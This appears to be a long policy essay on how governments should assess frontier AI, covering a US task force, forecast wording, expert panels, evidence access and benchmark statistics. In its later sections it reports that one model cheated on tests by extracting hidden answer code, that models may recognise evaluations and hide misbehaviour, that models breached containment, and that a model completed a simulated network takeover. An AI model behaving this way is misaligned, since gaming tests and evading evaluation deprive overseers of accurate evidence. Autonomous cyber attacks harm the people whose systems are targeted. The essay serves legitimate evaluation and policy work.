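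The force's name needs explaining because its remit is wider than what specialists call "superintelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The force therefore covers AI in general, and a finding that hospitals already use super intelligence might mean only that they have software for reading X-rays. The report should define the term on its first page.

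The White House released few details, so much of what outsiders know about the charter comes from press reports. The charter requires the force to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. The 120 days began when the force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the report, which had not appeared by early December, is due around 12 February 2027. The work may continue after the deadline or pass to a government agency.

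The design has advantages. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and his three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, so its findings will reach people who can act on them. One vice chair, Emil Michael, is also building a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Few independent panels could get that information. The 120-day deadline is short but not reckless, at least for a team that can draw on existing research.

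The weakness is that several of the answers seem to have been settled before the review began. On 30 September, days before he took charge, Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Examining those laws is part of the force's job. Officials also told The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Hindustan Times, that the force would leave the industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks. Anyone qualified to lead such a review will have opinions, but these cover much of what the review was supposed to find out.

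Policy is also moving ahead of the report. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January. The government's report on AI risks is due about two weeks later. If the controls are useful, it would be foolish to wait for the report, and companies can revise them later. But a finding in February that the standards are too weak would embarrass the people who had just agreed to them.

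A mandate to guard against "overregulation" assumes a verdict in advance, because assessors must know how large the risks are before they can tell which rules are excessive. The concern is reasonable, since bad rules cost money and delay useful products. A more neutral mandate would have assessors estimate, for each proposed rule, the harm from adopting it if the danger proved small and the harm from going without it if the danger proved large.

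Companies' duty to report incidents looks like the most open question. The reported charter leaves it undecided. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a November meeting about national reporting standards and ways to encourage banks, energy firms and others to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force's findings will probably be most useful on this question, because its members have information that outsiders lack and have said less in advance about their conclusions.

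The force has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses of AI that can help or harm, and control of the models. This report could give the force evidence that is somewhat independent of its politics, though perhaps not very, because the council's co-chair, the venture capitalist David Sacks, also takes part in the force. Two simple changes would help. The White House could publish the charter, and the council could publish its evidence before the force publishes recommendations, so that readers can see where the two differ.

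### How wording moves the answers

Even with a good mandate, the team must write its own questions, and small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. At the December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That would be true if the threat were immediate for only three banks, or if it would reach every bank but not until 2028, so the statement is of very little use to a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption this winter.

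The best-known evidence on wording comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers conducted in 2023 and published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2025. Its milestones included "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", when the same is true of every occupation. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second.

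The 69-year gap is strange. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would also beat them at every job, and the second milestone should come no later than the first. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time the economy would need to adopt the machines. But the survey defined the second milestone as the point when all occupations *could* be automated, whether or not any employer had done it. RAND discloses that language models did the primary drafting of the report and researchers checked the facts, so its interpretations deserve a second look. Perhaps "task" made respondents think of translating a page, while "occupation" made them think of a nurse on a night shift, though the survey can't confirm this. Whatever the cause, a government that asked only one of the two questions would have formed a very different impression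 of how long it had, depending on which one it chose.

Wording can also change the answer when the definition stays the same. The survey gave some researchers a probability, such as 50 per cent, and asked by what year the milestone would be that likely. It gave others a number of years and asked for the probability. Someone with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both, but on average the second version produced later dates. Sarma and colleagues say such framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. A team can at least detect the problem by splitting its experts at random between the two versions and publishing both results, which takes almost no extra work.

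The answers are also unstable over time. The median date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year, and the median date for full automation was 48 years earlier. Dates that move this much in a year are not a sound basis for planning, although a shift towards earlier dates was reasonable after the public's first experience of ChatGPT and other events in AI that year.

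Clearer definitions would narrow the disagreement and show which parts of it are real, but they would not end it. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do *most* economically valuable work at or above human level. That is a much lower bar than beating people at *every* task, so two experts could give dates decades apart just because they had different definitions in mind. But the RAND team also finds that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

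### Rewriting "When will AGI arrive?"

A minister who asks when AGI will arrive usually has a more specific worry, such as an attack on the power grid or a wave of redundancies. The team should identify that worry and write a question with four parts: a definition of the event, a date, a rule for who will decide whether it happened and how, and a condition setting out what the forecaster should assume about the rest of the world. Teams most often leave out the condition. As Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular policy would change the odds.

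For a security minister deciding when to activate emergency plans, the question might become:

> Before 1 January 2029, will any AI system, working alone, complete at least 10 of a set of 20 software projects that each take a skilled engineer three weeks or more? Answer once assuming that from 2027 governments require a licence to train the largest models, and once assuming that they do not.

The RAND paper suggests that if AI systems could complete multi-week software projects, expectations of slow progress would need revising. An institute independent of the developers would write the projects, keep them secret and publish the results. The question specifies how the tests will be made instead of naming an existing benchmark, because leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. The question would be void if the institute had no access to the strongest systems in the last six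 months of 2028, because counting it as a "no" would reward companies for keeping testers out.

A government worried that AI could speed up its own development might ask:

> In the last three months of 2027, will AI systems do most of the work in more than half of the research tasks at any company that signed the White House accord? Assume that no signatory halts training for longer than a month that year.

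Sarma and colleagues suggest 50 per cent as a possible trigger for rethinking longer timelines. The best existing figures come from the companies, which choose their own tasks and graders. In this assessment, an outside auditor would draw a random sample of, say, 200 tasks at each company and grade them against a published guide. The accord's signatories have already agreed to hire auditors to monitor model safety, so the government could ask the signatories to include this work, but the accord is voluntary and gives the government no power to insist.

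The employment minister's question has no need to mention intelligence at all:

> Will the number of people under 25 working in customer service be at least 20 per cent lower in the last quarter of 2029 than in the last quarter of 2026, according to the national labour force survey? Assume that total employment falls by no more than 2 per cent.

The condition stops an ordinary recession from producing a "yes". A "yes" still would not show that AI caused the fall, since companies might have moved the jobs abroad. That may not matter much to a minister deciding how many retraining places to fund, but a minister considering a tax on AI would need to know the cause. The team would then need to compare customer service with similar jobs that AI cannot yet do.

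Conditional questions can produce misleading forecasts if forecasters treat the condition as evidence. Suppose governments are most likely to introduce licences after AI has made a frightening leap. A forecaster who is told that licences exist might conclude that the leap has happened, and so give the three-week milestone a higher probability with licences than without. A minister could then infer that licensing speeds AI up. To avoid this, the team should tell forecasters to assume that governments introduced the licences for an unrelated reason and that everything else is as they would otherwise expect.

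A precise question can miss an event that happens in a way its wording doesn't cover. AI systems might fail at three-week software projects but become very good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations, and the security minister's question would still resolve as "no". Asking several narrow questions about a worry is safer than asking one, and the team should also give experts room to describe dangers it did not think of.

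Before putting a question to experts, the team can test it on two colleagues who had no part in writing it. The team describes an invented future to both, with a few awkward details, such as a system that finished ten of the projects but was restarted once by a human. If one colleague decides that the event has happened and the other that it hasn't, the question needs another draft.

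## Choosing experts, managing their interests and getting inside information

The people who know most about frontier AI often work for the companies under assessment. An engineer at a leading developer may have used an unreleased model for months, while a professor has only the version on sale. Sarma and colleagues think developers are best placed to track how far AI has automated their own research, and that outsiders guessing from indirect signals would be far less reliable. But the engineer's salary, and perhaps the value of her shares, depends on the company doing well, which gives her a reason to play down dangers that could bring regulation and to talk up abilities that impress investors.

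Academics often have ties to the industry too. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) wants the leading AI research conference to help scientists agree on questions that matter for policy, though he acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding. Barring everyone with such ties would exclude much of the field, but a government can keep companies from assessing their own work by restricting which jobs people with ties to them can do.

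### Three expert panels

The *International AI Safety Report* keeps frontier AI developers out of the writing but lets them comment on a draft. Bengio and colleagues list more than 30 writers for the 2026 edition, mostly from universities, think tanks and nonprofits, none of whom lists a frontier developer as an employer. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to the governments' nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

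This division of labour is sensible, because a company reviewer can point out that a test used an outdated model but cannot delete a finding. It also gives the writers a lot of power. Bommasani, one of the writers in 2026, notes that the series does not require its sources to be peer reviewed. The writers choose sources by their own judgement of quality, so the choice of writers matters a great deal.

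The United Nations included company employees as members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from a list drawn up by the Secretary-General. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people had applied through an open call. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own models. These members presumably know things that academics don't, but they also help write the findings.

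Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must also disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. But in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in July that the first report contained no declarations from individual members. The panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The critics stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. They compared the panel with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and with the UN's climate panel, where a standing committee reviews confidential declarations.

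Tucker and colleagues are right to prefer published declarations of interest. Without them, a reader can look up where a panel member works, but not whether she owns shares in a rival company or advises a start-up. Their worry that governments might filter the panel's findings has less support, since the UN says its officials neither review nor approve them. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's main summary line by line.

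The EU has the strictest rules. Its scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. They must declare their interests publicly, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The ban does not mention shares, which members would have to declare.

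The ban does not exclude former employees, and members include Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. Former staff bring inside knowledge without still being paid by a developer, but that knowledge goes out of date quickly. The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 and announced the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Someone who left a developer just before applications opened would have been almost a year out of date when the panel was announced. The regulation also creates a reserve list of qualified applicants, which any government that expects to need an assessment quickly would do well to copy.

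These panels are less independent of one another than they look. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. Going by the names that the European Commission and Bengio's team have published, at least ten of the EU panel's 60 members wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 report. The field is small, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but a minister who hears the same conclusion from all three has not heard three independent opinions.

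A government task force, such as the American Super Intelligence Force, puts officials in charge and invites outsiders as needed. It can work faster, but the officials choose which outsiders to hear. Publishing a list of everyone they consulted and their employers would let readers see who was missing.

### Putting a team together

The team should write down the expertise each question needs before it considers any names, because teams that start with names tend to invite famous researchers and then have to find a role for them. The question about three-week software projects needs engineers who have run AI agents on long tasks and testers who know how models exploit loopholes. If the minister is really worried about the power grid, it also needs someone who has operated one. The question about young customer service workers needs a labour economist and probably someone who has managed a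 call centre.

Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, because AI forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods. People from other fields can also tell AI researchers which borrowed methods will fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They explain that the fault trees used for nuclear reactors assume that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is not true of AI systems that people can use for almost anything. An assessment may need both AI researchers and nuclear engineers to recognise that such a method exists and see where it fails.

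The team also needs at least two sceptics, since a lone dissenter often gives way. The senior advisers to the 2026 safety report included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that it is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. A team whose members all agreed with Hinton, or all agreed with Narayanan, would leave some of its assumptions unexamined.

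Each candidate should declare current and recent pay, contracts, shares, research grants, free computing time, relatives' jobs and any job offers under discussion. Former employees should say whether a confidentiality agreement still binds them. Candidates' public forecasts are also worth recording, because someone who has spent ten years warning about AI, or mocking such warnings, has a reputation at stake.

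Declaration forms cannot capture every interest that might bias a panel. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of some prominent members. Readers cannot tell whether this reflects bias or whether those topics deserve the most attention, because the panel did not explain how it ranked its topics. A page explaining the ranking would have helped more than another declaration of interests.

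People who are currently paid by an assessed company, or who own shares in one, should not be writers. They could still be reviewers or interviewees, provided that the team publishes their comments or a record of the interview. Researchers with a company grant could write about other subjects but not about that company. Someone outside the team should settle doubtful cases, because a chair who has spent months recruiting an expert will be reluctant to turn her away. The team will lose some up-to-date knowledge under these rules and will recover only part of it through interviews.

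Writers and reviewers should be different people, as on the safety report. From the first day, the team should log who saw which non-public material, on what date, in what form and under what conditions. The log should include AI tools, since the companies under assessment make most of the good ones. Sarma and colleagues named GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus as the models that drafted their text. If an assessment were drafted this way, people would need to check every passage about the makers of those models with special care.

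### Routes to non-public information

Under a voluntary testing agreement like AISI's, a government laboratory can measure what a model does without relying on the company's scores, but it cannot confirm that the company provided its strongest system or that the version on sale will behave the same way. The company can also refuse access, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1.

Testers who depend on a company's goodwill also have a reason to be tactful, even if they take no money from it. The EU's AI Office is working on a partial solution, and in July 2026 it discussed with 19 organisations a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, 2026). Evaluators should be free of the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. Such scores would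 identify a consultancy that earns half its income from one developer, but they would be less likely to identify a nonprofit that softens a finding because it wants access to the next model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside AI companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed Anthropic to the idea. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Embedded evaluators could examine models that the company never releases, check whether safety tests took place when the company said they did, and choose at random which research tasks to grade. That would be an improvement on the developers' own figures in AISI's letter to the Prime Minister.

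The weakness is that the company hosting the evaluators sets the terms. It can withdraw a voluntary offer, and evaluators who work alongside its engineers for a year may come to share their view of what counts as a serious problem. Before relying on such evidence, a government should check the contract for who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether they may report a danger to officials without the company's permission.

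Legal powers let a government get information without relying on companies' goodwill. The EU has been able to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The scientific panel can also ask the AI Office to request information from a company. One member has to make the case, with the support of at least a third of the panel, and the office then weighs the need for the information against the protection of trade secrets. Only the members working on that task see the answer, through a secure system.

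EU officials have already used these powers. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, the panel contributed questions to formal requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the office asked for every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Asking rivals the same question makes their answers easier to compare, and a legal request can cover incidents that a company would not have disclosed voluntarily.

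Even so, the answers come from the companies. The EU can fine a company for misleading it, but an incident that nobody at the company noticed will not appear in any reply, and the 36 people in the evaluation unit cannot check everything. Governments outside the EU lack these powers unless they pass similar laws, so many will depend on voluntary access or on other countries' findings.

A classified annex helps when publishing the evidence would cause harm, for example by revealing a trick that defeats a model's safeguards. Companies may also share more if only cleared officials will read it. Jackson and colleagues call for "transparent and tiered disclosure", which would let different readers see different amounts of detail. Since the public cannot check an annex, the team could get a few independent scientists cleared to read it and ask them to say publicly whether it supports the published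 findings.

These routes are most useful together, as long as each gives the team new information. Suppose a company claims that AI does most of the work in half its research tasks. The team could use a legal request to get the company's definitions and totals, have an embedded evaluator grade a random sample, and ask a government laboratory to try the same model on similar tasks that the laboratory chooses. If the evaluator and the laboratory had to use a list of tasks chosen by the company, they would mostly be checking the company's calculations.

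### Citing evidence that readers cannot inspect

Tucker and colleagues found that the UN report warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, without explaining how it corrected for this. An assessment team may have no better evidence, but it can say where its evidence comes from. For example, it can write "found" only for what it measured itself, "saw" for company data it inspected, and "the company reported" for everything else.

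A claim that matters to the conclusions needs more detail. An invented example might read:

> Company A reported that AI did most of the work in 40 per cent of its research tasks in early 2027. Two authors read the company's grading guide and regraded 60 tasks that the company had selected. They agreed with the company's grade on 51. No author saw the other tasks. The company asked for one project name to be removed from this paragraph and requested no other changes.

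A reader can tell from this that the grading was reasonable but that the 40 per cent could still be badly wrong, because the company picked the sample. The team should also say what it would have concluded without the figure. The secrecy matters little if the finding would stay the same, but if the finding would no longer hold, the minister needs to know that it depends on one company's word.

When a company refuses to share something, the report should name the company and describe the request. A minister learns far more from "Company B declined to provide its incident records" than from "there is no evidence of serious incidents at Company B". Naming the company also gives other companies a small reason to cooperate.

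### Whether a broad panel produces bland findings

Critics of large panels argue that people with very different views can agree only on statements too weak to be useful. Simple arithmetic supports them. If each member independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a strongly worded finding, and one objection were enough to remove it, the finding would survive a panel of ten about 60 per cent of the time, but a panel of 40 only about 13 per cent.

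Members of the UN panel say in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that they broadly agree with the text and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. But co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel also had only three months between its first meeting and its first report, which left little time to work through hard disagreements.

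Yet the members made strong statements, including that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. A broad panel can do this when the evidence is strong. It has more difficulty with claims that experts dispute, such as how soon a danger will arrive, and ministers often need those claims most.

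A small group can be bolder than a large panel, as Lighthill was when he reviewed British AI research alone. But readers of a one-man report cannot tell how many other experts would agree with him. A large panel can show this if it tries to agree on a description of the dispute instead of a single answer. Sarma and colleagues suggest sorting disagreements into those about facts, theories and values. A test could settle a factual dispute, such as whether AI can find flaws in power station software. The minister should decide disputes about values, such as how much of that danger the country should accept.

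Panels already have ways to record dissent. Bommasani describes how the climate panel seeks agreement through discussion instead of votes. When its authors can't agree, they can set out rival interpretations and use standard terms tied to probability ranges. The procedures the UK government (2024) published for the *International AI Safety Report* also allow the report to note dissenting views.

Different decisions can also need different levels of support. On the EU's 60-member panel, 20 members can seek information from a company, but 31 must agree to issue a formal alert about one. This makes sense because an unnecessary question wastes some staff time, while a false alert could seriously damage a company. An assessment team could require a majority for its headline findings and let any two members publish a signed dissent of up to a page, as long as they say what evidence would change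 their minds.

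## Measuring what current AI systems can do, with the error stated

A test score describes an AI system under particular conditions. Testers choose the tasks, the tools and computing power the system gets, the number of runs and what counts as success. Changing any of these can change the score even if the system stays the same. Ministers often see only the score, like a car buyer who sees a fuel consumption figure but not whether it was measured on a motorway or in heavy traffic.

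### What moves a score

The choice of tasks usually matters most. METR measures its time horizons, which official reports often cite, on a suite of software tasks that it expanded to 228 in January (METR, 2026). Only 31 of these would take a skilled person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The strongest models already succeed at most of the short tasks, so their measured time horizons depend largely on a few dozen long ones.

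The tasks also have to work. When METR revised its suite, it dropped 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definition or the estimated human time of another 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could earn the points without doing the work. Even a careful team therefore had to fix or drop 40 per cent of its tasks. A government using someone else's benchmark should have people attempt a sample of the tasks before it trusts the scores.

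A model also needs software around it, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools and feeds back the results of each action. METR ran the same models on the same tasks with its old testing software and its replacement. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Random variation explains some of these changes, but METR's statistical tests suggest that o3 does perform better with the old software.

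Drawing out the best a model can do, which specialists call elicitation, takes effort. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff first try a new model on a small set of tasks, choose a scaffold and fix trivial failures. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Testers don't always get that long with an unreleased model. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks, and it reported both numbers in its published summary.

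Computing budgets also affect test results. In its suite of short cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) so that results stay comparable over time. The institute acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that results under this limit understate what the newest models can do.

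Safety filters can lower a score too. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of long professional tasks on which the best model scored 12 per cent. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, that model was Claude Opus 5.5, but GPT-6 Astra leads when the three fields where filters intervened are excluded. A bank choosing a product should count refusals as failures, but a security ministry worried about stolen models or defeated safeguards needs a test without the filters.

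Testers can reduce the risk that a model saw the questions in training by keeping them secret or replacing them often. Sarma and colleagues suggest benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that a program generates on the spot, and secret question sets under strict access controls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that uses test data developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy may not be enough, because a developer could train on similar work and raise its score without intending to. The LessWrong critique *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's earlier suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, and their topics were public.

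One easy check is to score the public and secret tasks separately. When METR (2026) left out the public tasks, about 15 per cent of the suite, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. It is more likely that the model scored well on them because they include several optimisation problems, which it is especially good at. Whatever the cause, five tasks accounted for almost all of the drop.

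The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, which helps, but it warns that a later model that misbehaves less may have learned to evade detection. Checking for this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Running more tests would not help, because a model that holds back could do so in every one.

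### What NIST recommends

NIST has published two documents on these questions in 2026. One, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, announced a draft guide in January, with comments open until 31 March. The guide covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. It is voluntary, and a team should look for a final version before citing it.

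NIST's *New Report* explains that a single percentage can mean two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 benchmark questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80 per cent. Its accuracy on other questions of the same kind, which is nearly always what ministers want to know, could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 86 per cent, because the testers might have happened to pick unusually easy or hard ones. NIST notes that one model can be clearly better than another on a benchmark without good evidence that it would also do better on similar questions.

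Repeating the same tasks does not remove this uncertainty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running those tasks ten more times would therefore give little information about how the model would do on a task it had never tried.

NIST also suggests a method used in other fields, the generalised linear mixed model. It estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. NIST tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and got much the same scores as a plain average, with narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. The method requires more assumptions, some of which testers can check.

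The method also shows differences in consistency that an average score hides. A group of models scored roughly 83 per cent on both a table-reading test and a logic test. When asked the same question repeatedly, a model tended to be right every time or wrong every time on the table test, but its answers varied more on the logic test. An office can learn to avoid mistakes that recur on the same questions, but it will struggle to plan around mistakes that vary between attempts.

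There is less guidance on testing AI agents. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testers, excludes agent tests because they raise extra issues, including the agent's reliability, the design of its scaffold and the setup of the sealed environment it works in. All of these matter in cyber security tests.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model could carry out a whole cyber attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,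 compared with 16 for the next best model.

Ten attempts are a small sample, so the true success rate could be far from 30 per cent. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 6.7 per cent, a model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 65 per cent, three or fewer successes would be just as rare.

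Some weeks later, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) and reported that it finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result runs from about 26 to 88 per cent and overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so the two tests do not establish that the success rate doubled.

Comparing the two versions directly shows the problem better than the overlap does. If they were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as six to three about 37 per cent of the time. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, the institute would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which may be expensive because each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

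The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it. Together, the results make a real improvement more likely than not. Assessors can report that, but they cannot say how large the improvement was.

The earlier failure at Cooling Tower also shows why a score of zero needs a stated error. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31 per cent, so a test that small cannot establish that the model is incapable of the task. Even a low success rate can matter if attackers can keep trying. At 30 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83 per cent, and at 7 per cent per attempt it is about 30 per cent.

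These intervals cover only chance variation between attempts on one simulated network. They don't cover how a model would do on a different network or against active defenders. The institute gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The simulation had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. On a real network, the first failed attempt might get the attacker thrown out. The institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

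### How METR turns passes and failures into hours

A time horizon looks like a direct measurement, but it is the output of a statistical model. METR runs each AI system several times on every task, records each attempt as a pass or a failure, and fits a curve that predicts success from the time the task would take a person:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the value of *t* at which the success rate is one half. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of roughly 0.6. With that slope, a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes. With a slope of 1, the 80 per cent horizon would be three hours.

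Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve through those successes reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length, so METR overestimated their horizons. METR says the correction cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

The curve can also give odd results when nobody has made a mistake. A METR researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than it really did. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, and removing them made it steeper.

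The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of the researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on the whole, because errors push some tasks to the top of the list. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though the researcher stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

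Most of the reasonable alternatives tested lowered the newest models' 50 per cent horizons, but generally kept them inside the published intervals, which are wide. In January, before the correction, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. An assessment could fairly report this as "about five hours, plausibly three to twelve". It should also include METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

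The hours in a horizon are how long skilled people take to do a task, not how long an AI system can work on its own (METR, 2026). The people METR times know little about the project in advance, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work than two hours of an experienced employee's.

### Scoring rules that change the headline

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score attempts that succeeded by exploiting the test, and its decision greatly affected the measured result.

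| How METR treated cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, which shows how little data remained once METR left out the cheating. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

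The usual rule is the best choice for a headline, because it gives no credit for work the model did not do. But the true figure could be lower than 11.3 hours, because undetected cheating still counts as success. It could also be higher, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had no other way. A better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. The cheating rate is also a finding, and it may matter more than the horizon to a minister deciding whether to let such a system work on government computers.

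The harness, the software through which a model takes a test, can affect results as much as the scoring rules do. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on it with a harness called the Provider Adapter and 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both scores are genuine, but the neutral harness is fairer for comparing companies. The higher score is more useful to a government that wants to know what the system can do with the best tools available, although a model with tools tuned to one kind of puzzle may do much worse on other tasks. An assessment should report both scores and state which one it relies on.

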